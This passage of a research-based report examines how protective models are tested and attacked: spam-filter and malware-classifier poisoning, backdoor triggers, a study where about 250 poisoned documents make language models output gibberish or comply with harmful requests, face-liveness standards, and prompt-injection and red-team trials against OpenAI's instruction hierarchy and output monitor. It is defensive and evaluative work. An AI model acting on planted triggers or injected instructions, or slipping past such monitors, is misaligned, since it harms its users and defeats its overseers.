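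If the detectors that did worst against simple tricks also had the highest losses, that would support testing with criminals' current methods. Testing with a stronger attacker would have more support if losses fell after a vendor blocked the simple tricks, then rose again because criminals had switched to methods that only the harder test had covered. Most losses may also come from pages where nobody tried to fool the model, which Ji and Kim's results for Phishpedia make plausible. In that case, broader training data might prevent more theft than either kind of test.

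## Training data: testing whether a defence can be taught wrongly

Protective models need broad, recent training data, and much of it comes from people their owners do not know. Email users report spam, anyone can upload files to the services that supply malware samples, and other companies' antivirus engines often provide the labels. Some filters also retrain on their own verdicts. An attacker who can add examples through one of these routes may be able to change what the model learns without breaking into anything. The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that spammers help to train spam filters, and that by choosing their vocabulary they could make messages containing a particular word undeliverable (reported in Boing Boing, 2004).

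### Two attacks on a spam filter in 2004

A Bayesian spam filter learns from a user's sorted mail how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the scores of the words in a new message into one probability that the message is spam. John Graham-Cumming, who developed a Bayesian filter called POPFile, presented two attacks on it at a 2004 conference. He reviews them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

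In the first attack he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Paul Graham, the programmer whose 2002 essay had made these filters popular, explains in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers can get past a filter only by adding more words that suggest legitimate mail or using fewer that suggest spam. The words that best suggest legitimate mail are personal, such as friends' names and terms from the recipient's work, and a random draw from a dictionary rarely includes them. Random words can even help the filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) note that most dictionary words are uncommon, and that spammers had added such words so often that they were more typical of spam than of ordinary mail.

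The second attack used feedback from a remote image in each message, which revealed whether the message had reached the recipient. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the random words in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. But those words worked because they suited that user's mail, so a spammer would have to repeat the process for each recipient, which would take ten billion messages for a list of a million addresses. Blocking remote images also stops the feedback.

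In a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reports trying an easier version that used uncommon words found near his email address on public pages. His filter associated around 40% of them only with legitimate mail. He found this less effective than the 10,000 messages but considered it practical.

Both attacks were evasion because neither depended on changing the recipient's training data, though people usually call them "Bayesian poisoning". The second filter was the attacker's own, much like the copy of Proofpoint's filter.

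### When the filter learns from the attacker's mail

Guillion and Graham-Cumming also showed that a user's corrections can mistrain a filter. They padded three spam messages with ordinary words chosen to match a particular legitimate email. The messages got past POPFile, and when the user correctly marked them as spam, POPFile learned to treat those words as signs of spam. It then blocked the legitimate email. The attack exploited the way POPFile counted repeated words, which a simple cap on the count would fix.

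Even without a user's help, an attacker can mislead a spam filter that trains on its own classifications. In 2006 Graham-Cumming sent one such filter spam that contained invented words. The filter classified these messages correctly, but learning from them made real spam words weaker evidence of spam. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter, or about 3,400 for each one delivered.

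Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried to make a filter block legitimate mail. They added about a hundred common English words to every spam message in a public collection. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which implies that the false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 9.8%. A real attack on this scale would need most large spammers to cooperate, and any who refused would get more mail delivered than the rest. Stern, Mason and Shepherd also expected a filter with a long history of clean mail to change very slowly.

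In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could succeed with much less. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would label every attack email as spam.

Apart from a correction for rare words, SpamBayes gives each word the score

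score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a mailbox has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 10 spam messages (0.2%) and 100 legitimate ones (2%). Its score is 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, so it strongly suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack emails contain the word, it now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.52. Most words are rare in both kinds of mail, so a hundred very long emails can do this to much of the language at once.

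In one experiment, attack emails that each contained 90,000 common words made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, while the effect on spam was marginal. The attack emails were very long, though. At 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail combined, so a check on message size would have detected them.

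Nelson and colleagues also targeted single emails, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000, which is 6% (the paper's "16%" is a slip). When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, SpamBayes changed its verdict on 60% of the 20 targets. These attack emails need only the words of one message, so they are much less conspicuous than emails containing a whole dictionary.

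### Hidden triggers in malware classifiers

Users will soon complain about a spam filter that blocks a third of their legitimate mail. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. The attacker has taught the model to associate that pattern with harmless inputs.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a pattern could reach a security vendor. Vendors buy labelled files from platforms that accept uploads from anyone and label them with a pool of antivirus engines. An attacker can't control those engines but can upload harmless programs that contain the pattern, which the engines correctly label harmless. A model trained on these programs may learn that the pattern is a sign that a program is harmless, and the attacker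 then adds the pattern to malware.

The team chose its patterns with a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's classifications. The main tests used the EMBER data, which has 600,000 training files, and the attacker typically altered 6,000 of them. The detection rate in the table covers only malware that the clean model caught, so it would be 100% without the attack.

| Detector | Trigger | Share of training files altered | Detection rate with the trigger |
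|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 8 features, freely chosen | 1% | under 3% |
| EMBER neural network | 128 features, freely chosen | 1% | 0.75% |
| EMBER decision trees | 17 features that can be edited in real files | 1% | 55.8% |
| PDF malware detector | 30 editable features | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android malware detector | 30 editable features | 2% | 42.9% |

Without the trigger, the accuracy of the decision trees changed by less than 0.1% on average, and that of the Android detector by no more than 0.03%.

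The first two rows assume an attacker who can set feature values at will, so the third is a better guide to the risk for Windows programs. It is still a rough guide, because the results evidently vary a good deal. In other runs with the same 17 features, an attacker who could only query the model reduced detection to 44.6%, although Severi and colleagues describe that attacker as slightly weaker than one with full access.

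The validity check lowers the estimate further. When the team put the trigger into real malware and ran it in a sandbox, only 61% to 66% of the files that could take the trigger still worked. Because other files could not take the trigger at all, the attacker could use at most 47% of the malware. An attacker writing new malware could avoid much of this loss by designing it around the trigger. The attacker also has to know which features the detector uses, as Skylight did after a few days with Cylance.

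### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a trigger

An accuracy test measures how a model handles the files in the test set, and those files almost never contain the trigger. EMBER's test set has 100,000 malicious files. If ten of them contained the trigger and the model missed all ten, the detection rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points.

Testing the model on a held-out part of the incoming data, as owners often do, doesn't reveal the poisoning. Some of the attacker's harmless files will land in the test set with correct labels, and the model will classify them correctly. The poisoned files may even make the model look slightly more accurate.

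A tester also cannot try every possible pattern, because there are more than 10²² ways to choose eight of EMBER's 2,351 features, even before choosing their values. An evasion test would find a trigger only if it happened to make the right edit.

### How much altered data is enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large a language model's training set was. Researchers have usually expressed the attacker's share as a percentage, which suggests that larger training sets are safer. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase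 followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to a task. There the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

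These were simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training afterwards, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their triggers.

The model in the fine-tuning experiment most resembles a protective model, because it also chooses between two outcomes, complying or refusing. The result probably applies best to filters built by fine-tuning a language model. But the attacker in that experiment also wrote the wrong answers the model learned from, whereas Severi's attacker had to accept whatever label the antivirus engines gave.

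For other classifiers, the SpamBayes formula suggests that the answer depends on what the attacker wants to teach. If the mailbox in the earlier example were ten times as large, with the word equally common, the same 101 emails would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.17. To get the original effect, the attacker would need about ten times as many. A word that occurs nowhere in the clean mail is different. SpamBayes corrects the score of a rare word as follows:

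corrected score = (*kx* + *np*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *p* is the uncorrected score, *n* is the number of training emails containing the word, *x* is a starting assumption and *k* is the weight given to it. If a new word appears only in spam, *p* is 1. With *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, nine emails raise its score to 0.95, whether the mailbox has a thousand other messages or a million. One word seldom decides how an email is classified. Still, a fixed number of examples can teach a model something new, but the number needed to overturn what it has learned from clean data grows with the amount of that data.

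A large training set may offer a malware classifier little protection against a hidden trigger, because the trigger is often a new pattern. Severi and colleagues say vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. In a set of 100 million, an attacker would have to poison a million files if the attack requires 1% of the total, but only 6,000, or 0.006%, if it requires the same number whatever the total. The experiments on EMBER don't show which is closer to the truth, because the team varied the number of poisoned files but not the size of the full training set. A tester can check this directly for a particular model by training it on two different amounts of clean data with the same number of marked files.

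### Countermeasures and their costs

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each email before learning from it. They trained a small filter with and without the email and counted the mistakes each version made on other mail. In a small trial, the test identified every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the emails aimed at a single target, because they affect how the filter treats a message that has not arrived yet. Retraining for each item also takes too much computation for a model with millions of training files, although an owner could test whole batches or suppliers this way.

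Their other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds after each round of training. SpamBayes no longer marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing suspicious files from the training data. The best, an isolation forest, looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest. Against the more conspicuous triggers, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and restored detection to at least 99%. It also removed roughly 11,000 to 15,000 files from the harmless class, which could matter because vendors already struggle to collect enough varieties of legitimate software. The method worked only when the team limited it to the 32 most important features. On the full set, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

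The same method removed only about 200 of the 6,000 when the trigger was stealthier, built from values that often occur together in real harmless programs. But this trigger was also much weaker. When it used features that can be edited in real files, it left the detection rate at 83% to 85%, compared with 41% to 59% for the conspicuous triggers the team reports alongside it. An attacker facing a well-run filter may therefore have to give up much of the attack's effect to avoid being noticed. The weaker trigger is still useful to someone who can send many files, and the team did not show that a stealthy attacker can't do better.

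Added content can't lower a monotonic model's score, so a model like the one in PEberus also resists any trigger that only adds features, such as the Android one, whatever its training data contained. The drawback is again more false positives.

Owners can also make the model learn more slowly, which Stern and colleagues' reasoning about long histories supports, or accept data from fewer people, which makes it harder to submit thousands of files unnoticed. But owners use outside data to familiarise the model with new attacks and new legitimate software, and both measures limit this.

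### Auditing the training process

A tester who can't find a trigger by querying the model can still examine how an attacker might plant one. The tester first lists every person and automated system, including contractors, that can add an example or assign or change a label. For each route, the tester asks how much one person can contribute and whether that person can predict the label. The tester can then estimate how much effort it would take to poison a given percentage of the training data. If an account on a sample-sharing platform can upload 20 files a day, an attacker with ten accounts can supply 6,000 files in a month. Severi's attack used correctly labelled files, so independent labelling is not enough protection.

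The tester then examines how new data is handled before the next model is trained and released. Useful checks include limiting how much of a training set comes from one source, searching for groups of near-identical files, and comparing the old and new models on a trusted collection that outsiders cannot add to. If the models disagree about a file, someone should be able to trace the change to the new data that caused it. The tester should also find out what happens when a check fails, because an unread warning will not stop the next model from going live.

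The tester can use a harmless marker to find out whether these checks work. With the owner's permission, the tester adds a distinctive but meaningless pattern to some harmless files and submits them through the normal route to a separate copy of the training system. The test must use a copy because a marker that reached the live model would be a real backdoor. If the checks miss the files, the tester lets the copy retrain and compares its verdicts on malicious files with and without the marker.

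Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest one more comparison, using a pattern that resembles the marker. Suppose the retrained copy catches 190 of 200 malicious files as they are, 188 with the similar pattern and 120 with the marker. It has learned the marker specifically, and the owner knows that this number of planted files can get past the checks and affect the model. If it catches 189 with the marker, the checks still missed the planted files, but there were too few to affect the model. Repeating the test with 50, 250 and 1,000 planted files gives a rough idea of how many it takes.

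Finally, the tester checks whether the owner could recover. The owner should be able to produce the exact files and labels used to train the current model, with their sources and dates, and confirm that nobody has replaced the model since training. To test this, the tester can name one supplier, ask for every model trained on its data, and time how long the owner takes to remove that data and retrain. Some systems can't remove data this way. For instance, a spam filter that stores only word counts can't subtract the counts from a message it has deleted.

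Restoring an earlier model is quicker than training a clean one, but it helps only if the earlier model predates the poisoned data, which may have arrived months before anyone noticed. The earlier model will also miss some newer threats. The owner has to know in advance how much less it would detect, and whether other defences could cover the gap while a clean model is trained.

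## Face recognition and liveness checks: testing to a published standard

In the cases described so far, the testers or contest organisers set their own rules. Companies that sell face checks more often pay a laboratory to test their product against a published standard, because banks and other customers ask for the result.

### Matching a face and checking that it is live

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie. A face recognition model turns each face into a row of numbers, and the system accepts the match if the rows are similar enough. A photograph of the customer held up to the camera could match just as well, so a liveness check, or presentation attack detection, judges whether a living person is in front of the camera.

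Face recognition and liveness checks do not replace each other. A liveness check alone would not have stopped the man who used wigs to get fake licences past ID.me, because he was a living person in front of a camera.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data before it reaches the face model, for example with software that poses as a webcam. A product that stops presentation attacks can still accept injected images. Its liveness model may have learned to detect fakes by the edge of a phone or the surface of a silicone mask, and an injected recording of a real face has neither.

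Good liveness checks may even encourage injection. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the best systems easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. The European Association for Biometrics also considers presentation attacks mostly manual, whereas someone who has found a way to inject data can do so in large volumes, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

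### How a laboratory tests liveness

The main standard is ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers only attacks at the camera or other sensor, and it defines two error rates:

- APCER = attacks of one kind accepted as genuine / all attacks of that kind
- BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks / all genuine attempts

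APCER is the attack success rate per attempt for one kind of attack, and BPCER is the false positive rate. Attacks are of the same kind if they use objects made by the same method from different people's faces, such as silicone masks from one process.

The standard sets no pass mark, so laboratories add their own. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains the terms at one widely used US laboratory for a test of the liveness check alone:

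| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacks | photographs, paper masks, short videos on a screen | silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Kinds of attack | 6 | 5 |
| Cost of materials per kind | up to $30 | up to $300 |
| People taking part | 10 | 10 |
| Attack presentations | 900 | 750 |
| Success rate allowed | 0% | 1% |

iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026), from August, describes the procedure. The tester had up to eight hours for each kind of attack and made one genuine attempt for every three attacks, up to 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts. The people being imitated cooperated and could supply high-quality photos and videos of themselves. After each attempt the device displayed only whether the liveness check had been passed. None of the 900 attacks succeeded.

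iBeta added a third level in 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, describes custom-made, highly realistic masks and testers who adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the product. The limits on money and time are looser, so the tester can think about each attempt. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 900 attacks of three kinds on two phones, again without a success.

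An attack that never succeeds in a test may still work occasionally. If one kind of mask had a 1% chance of getting through, 150 independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time. At 2%, they would all fail about 5% of the time. The other 750 attacks in a Level 1 test don't help, because they don't involve that mask. The attempts are also not fully independent, since testers reuse the same objects. Idiap (2025), another laboratory, made 100 attacks of each kind with only ten objects.

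iBeta's 2022 guide attributes the levels to the ISO standard, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out that they belong to iBeta's own programme. Differences between laboratories support this. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab with no errors* describes a Level 3 test in which the laboratory made 100 attacks of four kinds. If it divided them evenly, each kind had 25 attempts, and an attack that worked one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 25 times. A "Level 3" pass with no errors can therefore mean different things.

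The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, runs a separate certification. Under the rules iBeta summarised in 2022, a system could pass the lower level if no more than 15% of attacks succeeded, and the higher level if no more than 7% did. FIDO tested the complete system, including the face matching, and also measured how it performed with genuine users, so these limits may be less lenient than they look.

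Neither the Incode letter nor iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) gives the false positive rate, which is in the laboratory's final report. A buyer who sees only the letter knows how many attacks failed but not how many customers the product would wrongly reject.

### Why the worst kind of attack matters more than the average

The ISO standard includes an example of two systems that each face ten kinds of attack, 100 times per kind. System A stops all attacks of nine kinds but none of the tenth. System B stops 85% of each kind. System A looks better on average because it stops 90% of all attacks.

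An attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past System A every time. Against System B, the same attacker succeeds 15% of the time, or 39% of the time if the system allows three independent attempts (1 − 0.85³). An attacker can find System A's weakness by trying each kind once, which takes at most ten attempts, and can then tell others which kind to use.

System A would be the better choice if something else prevented the tenth kind of attack, such as a guard who would notice a mask. Without such protection, an attacker can choose the tenth kind, and the average hides how often it succeeds. ISO therefore tells laboratories to rate each kind separately, and defines the overall rate for a given level of attacker effort as the rate for the most successful kind.

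iBeta's Level 2 limit of 1% allows seven successes in 750 attacks. The 2022 guide doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the total or to each kind of attack. If it applies to the total, all seven successes could come from the same kind of mask, which would then have worked in 4.7% of its 150 attempts.

### What NIST found when it compared 82 algorithms

The largest public comparison shows how much the kind of attack matters. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) report NIST's test of 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran the software on its own computers with about 20,000 stored attack images and videos and 21,000 genuine ones. The nine kinds of attack were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only the kinds that several developers handled well.

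The table gives the best results for detecting impersonation in still images. For the middle column, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images. For the last column, the threshold let through 1% of attacks.

| Kind of attack | Attacks missed | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands usually visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 0.5% | 0.6% |
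| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

Different algorithms produced these results, so a buyer could not get all of them in one product. The zero for masks is also based on only 207 images.

The first two rows cover the same kind of attack, but zooming in made every algorithm less accurate, some considerably so. These algorithms had probably learned to look for the edge of a tablet or the fingers holding it, which fails when an attacker moves the tablet closer. The PDF detector that relied on font objects had a similar weakness.

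NIST also tested 27 of the algorithms on people trying to hide who they are, for example to enter a casino unrecognised. Results were generally worse for this task. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, even the best algorithm missed 62% of the type 4 attacks.

Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm against every kind of impersonation. Some algorithms also did better with video than with a still image from the same session.

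The study covered only software that judges an existing image or video. It excluded injection attacks, special cameras, and systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head. Using stored images made the comparison fair and repeatable, but no attacker could react to a failed attempt. NIST's list of its face reports up to August 2025 includes no second liveness evaluation.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested 21 complete liveness systems on smartphones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The department wanted them to reject no more than 3% of genuine users. Fifteen were passive, meaning the user doesn't have to do anything special. Only two of these stopped every attack. One met the 3% limit on both Android phones but exceeded it on an iPhone, and the other exceeded it on all three phones. A perfect score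 against attacks is therefore not enough to choose a product. The department kept the vendors anonymous, and the company behind the better system identified itself.

### Standards for injection attacks

None of these tests covers injection, and separate standards for it are still being developed. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). The Swedish standards institute, SIS, now sells a 2026 edition. It excludes presentation attacks, just as ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes injection, so a product needs both tests.

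In July 2026, Biometric Update described CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification in operation for injection attacks. It also reported that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already requires testing and documented evidence of injection detection in its standard for identity checks. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another sponsored article, reports that iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in June.

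An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. ISO still lists it as a working draft. The text may have changed a good deal since the first draft, ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), but that draft shows how different the approach is.

To test presentation attacks, a laboratory makes hundreds of attempts and calculates the success rate, whereas an evaluator following the draft looks for any attack that gets past the system. One success identifies a vulnerability, and repeating it at least once confirms that an attacker could exploit it. The middle level allows 25 person-days and requires at least ten kinds of false or altered sample and two methods of injecting them. The highest level requires at least 30 person-days, 15 kinds of sample and three methods. The evaluator also tests genuine users, and the system cannot pass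 if it rejects too many of them, for instance more than 15%.

The evaluator then rates each successful attack by adding up points for factors such as the time and expertise it took. For example, an attack with 20 to 29 points counts as "enhanced basic", and one with 40 or more as "high". Only attacks rated at or below the level of the test affect the result. A product can therefore pass the middle level even if the evaluator defeated it, as long as the attack was rated above that level.

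The draft also lets evaluators skip creating the false samples if they can't find a way to inject anything in the time allowed. The product then passes because it protected the camera's data, and nobody has tested whether its model can recognise a deepfake, a fabricated video of a real person's face. David Yambay of iBeta takes a similar view of testing under the European specification, telling Biometric Update that it doesn't much matter which part of a system stops an attack. This is reasonable for judging whether the product resists attack today. But if someone later finds a way round the camera protection, the certificate gives buyers no evidence that the next layer will work. Ponte and colleagues' malware detector showed how little a layer may stop once attackers have got past the earlier ones.

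One countermeasure in the draft is to ask the user to make movements in a random order, such as turning left and then right. More than a hundred orders are possible, so an attacker can't easily prepare a polished video in advance and may have to generate one live, which usually leaves more visible defects. The draft recommends choosing the order on the company's server, because an attacker may control the phone.

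### The 2022 competition: a score instead of a pass mark

The 2022 evasion competition had a face recognition track in which contestants could keep improving their attacks until it closed. Adversa AI, a security company, supplied photos of ten celebrities. Contestants had to alter each photo nine times, each time so that a model recognised it as a different one of the other celebrities, making 90 images in all. The score, out of a maximum of 90, depended on the model's confidence in the false identities.

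Contestants submitted image files and faced no liveness check, so the task was closer to injection than to holding a photo up to a camera. With no limit on queries, they sent 891,640 requests.

Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) reports that Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 points and Jérôme Rony came fourth with 89.984533. The model had failed by any reasonable standard, and the ranking depended on tiny differences in confidence. Meinke spent hours on a gain of 0.0005%, whereas a criminal would have stopped as soon as the system accepted the image.

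The number of requests is more useful for judging the risk. Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner, who came third, needed as few as 7.7 requests on average for a successful attack, but about 200 to reach their best score. Rony prepared his attacks on a surrogate model and needed only a few hundred requests in total. A limit on failed attempts might have stopped many of the other contestants but would have been less effective against him.

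The organisers also measured how closely each altered photo resembled the original, but this did not count towards the result, according to CUJO AI. Rony had the highest similarity score, 61.1 against Meinke's 54.3, so counting similarity could have changed the winner. Similarity matters more at a border, where an officer might notice a strange face, than in an unattended selfie check, where nobody may be looking at the photo.

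A laboratory's pass mark lets a buyer compare products that the same laboratory tested in the same way. The contest did not allow such comparisons, because everyone attacked one model. But it showed what happened when skilled people could keep learning from the model's outputs, which a Level 1 test with eight hours per kind of attack largely leaves out.

### What a certificate shows about an attacker who adapts

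Strictly speaking, no product is "ISO certified". According to iBeta's guide, a vendor may state only that its product conforms to the standard, and NIST, which oversees the laboratory's accreditation, forbids any claim that the product is certified. Accreditation means that independent auditors have checked iBeta's procedures, not the product.

A pass still shows that a product meets a minimum standard, and it is more convincing than a vendor's own testing because the vendor can't choose the attacks. A product that fails against a $30 paper mask is unfit for checking the identity of people opening bank accounts.

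iBeta warns that conformance is valid only for the version tested and that newer or older versions may not conform. Ryan Borgstrom, iBeta's director of biometrics, recommends continuous training, which helps a model keep up with attackers but soon leaves customers using a version that the laboratory has not tested.

iBeta also allows vendors one retry after a failure in the main testing phase. If a mask works 1% of the time, the product has a 22% chance of stopping all 150 attempts. A retry raises its overall chance of passing to about 39%, even if the vendor changes nothing. Some clients choose not to publish their letters, so iBeta's public list omits some products that have passed.

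An attacker who starts after the certificate is issued can also use a material or method that was not in the test. ISO acknowledges that nobody can list every possible kind of attack, that error rates for one set of attacks may not apply to another, and that a more experienced tester might succeed more often with the same materials. If the product is a phone app, the attacker can practise on it privately for weeks. Skylight spent a few days doing this with Cylance. Level 3 testing comes closer to what a determined attacker would do, but a real attacker can keep trying after the testers have stopped.

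Attacks also become easier over time. Yambay calls the rating system for injection attacks "a little bit future proof" because an attack can receive fewer points as the necessary expertise or equipment becomes more common. A certificate already issued does not reflect these changes. For example, an evaluator might get past a product with an attack worth 42 points, which is too difficult to count at the middle level. If new software reduces the attack to 35 points a year later, the same product would fail the same test. An owner with the full report can check for this by asking the laboratory to rate the earlier successful attacks again, which takes much less work than repeating the evaluation.

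## Defences around language models: why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

Anyone who can write can attack a language model, whereas attacking a face check usually takes a mask, a screen or special software. An assistant that summarises a user's email has to read messages from strangers, which may contain instructions to forward the user's files. This is called prompt injection, and it also affected phishing detectors built on language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get round the model's rules.

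*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and material to read. A model processes its operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same way. Developers try to compensate by training the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, or by adding a separate filter that screens inputs or outputs.

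The easiest way to test either defence is to replay attacks that worked on earlier models. Testers can repeat this after an update to check whether it has reopened an old weakness. But developers often train on the same published attacks, and a replayed attack can't change after it fails, whereas a tester can read the refusal, guess the reason for it and try something else.

### Ranking instructions by trust

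OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), system messages rank highest, followed by the developer of an application, the user, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. If *B* is the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C* is the set that satisfies the next instruction down, then

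new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* if they do not.

Suppose the developer requires every answer to be in JSON, a data format, and the user asks for a joke. The model can satisfy both by writing a joke in JSON. If the user asks for plain text, the model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the user's instruction.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an early version of this training had little effect on common prompt injections, as Willison (2024) reported that July in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. Rehberger advised against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

 

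Guo and colleagues tried to train a model to follow the hierarchy even under attack. During training, an attacker model had several tries at each task to make GPT-5 Mini break a higher-ranking rule. A short program checked every response, and the training rewarded those that kept the rule. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Refusing these counted as a failure, like a false positive in a spam filter. When the team left such tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the average helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

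### 127 testers with a cash incentive

The original GPT-5 Mini resisted 44% of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed collection of prompt injections, and the hardened version resisted all of them. An owner who tested only against this collection might have thought the problem was solved.

Guo and colleagues then hired 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs, and asked them to keep refining their attacks. Each tester received ten assignments, each of which paired one version of the system with one of 19 types of task, such as making the model reveal a secret PIN or use a banned word. For each pairing, OpenAI put up a bounty of $30 per assigned tester, usually $510 in total, and divided it among those who succeeded. Testers therefore had a reason to work on the hardest pairings and to keep their methods to themselves.

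For some of the testers, the hardened model also had an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response for broken rules. The table gives the published results. The number of broken tasks and the last two rows are calculated from those results.

| | GPT-5 Mini | Hardened model | Hardened model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Tasks broken | 98 (36.2%) | 31 (11.7%) | 19 (7.1%) |
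| Average attempts per task | 32.84 | 52.39 | 43.08 |
| Published success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Broken tasks divided by all attempts | 1.1% | 0.22% | 0.16% |
| Attempts per broken task | 91 | 448 | 608 |

Because there were only 19 types of task, a "task" in these results must mean one tester's work on one assignment. The 11.7% is therefore how often an individual tester succeeded, not the share of rules that at least one tester broke. About 14 testers attacked each type of task on the hardened model. If they worked independently and every type were equally hard, the chance that at least one of them succeeded on a given type would be 82%. The types probably differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 types every tester failed, a number that an owner with a secret to protect would need to know.

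The perfect score on the fixed collection and the 31 broken tasks are not directly comparable. The fixed attacks arrived through tools, while the published examples of the testers' tasks place the attack in a user or developer message. The testers' tasks also came from the dataset OpenAI had used to train the hardened model, which probably helped the model.

### How much harder the testers had to work

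Guo and colleagues report a success rate per attempt but don't define it. Dividing the share of broken tasks by the average number of attempts gives 1.1% for the original model and 0.22% for the hardened one, both lower than the published 1.5% and 0.4%. Only the monitored model's figure matches the published one after rounding.

The published rates may count several successes by the same tester on one task. They may also be averages of the testers' individual rates, which gives quick successes more weight. If one tester succeeds on the first attempt and another fails 99 times, their combined success rate is 1%, but the average of their individual rates is 50%.

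Dividing attempts by tasks broken gives one success for every 91 attempts on the original model and one for every 448 on the hardened model, about five times as many attempts. The published rates imply one success in about 67 attempts and one in 250, nearly four times as many. Testers therefore needed roughly four to five times as many attempts to break a task on the hardened model. The study does not report how many hours they spent.

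Guo and colleagues interpret the rise in attempts per task as a sign that testers put more effort into the hardened model. This may be partly true, but if testers stopped once they succeeded, they would have made more attempts against a stronger model anyway.

Hardening also made GPT-5 Mini's responses somewhat worse for ordinary users. In a comparison with OpenAI's older o1 model, the share of conversations in which GPT-5 Mini gave the better answer fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

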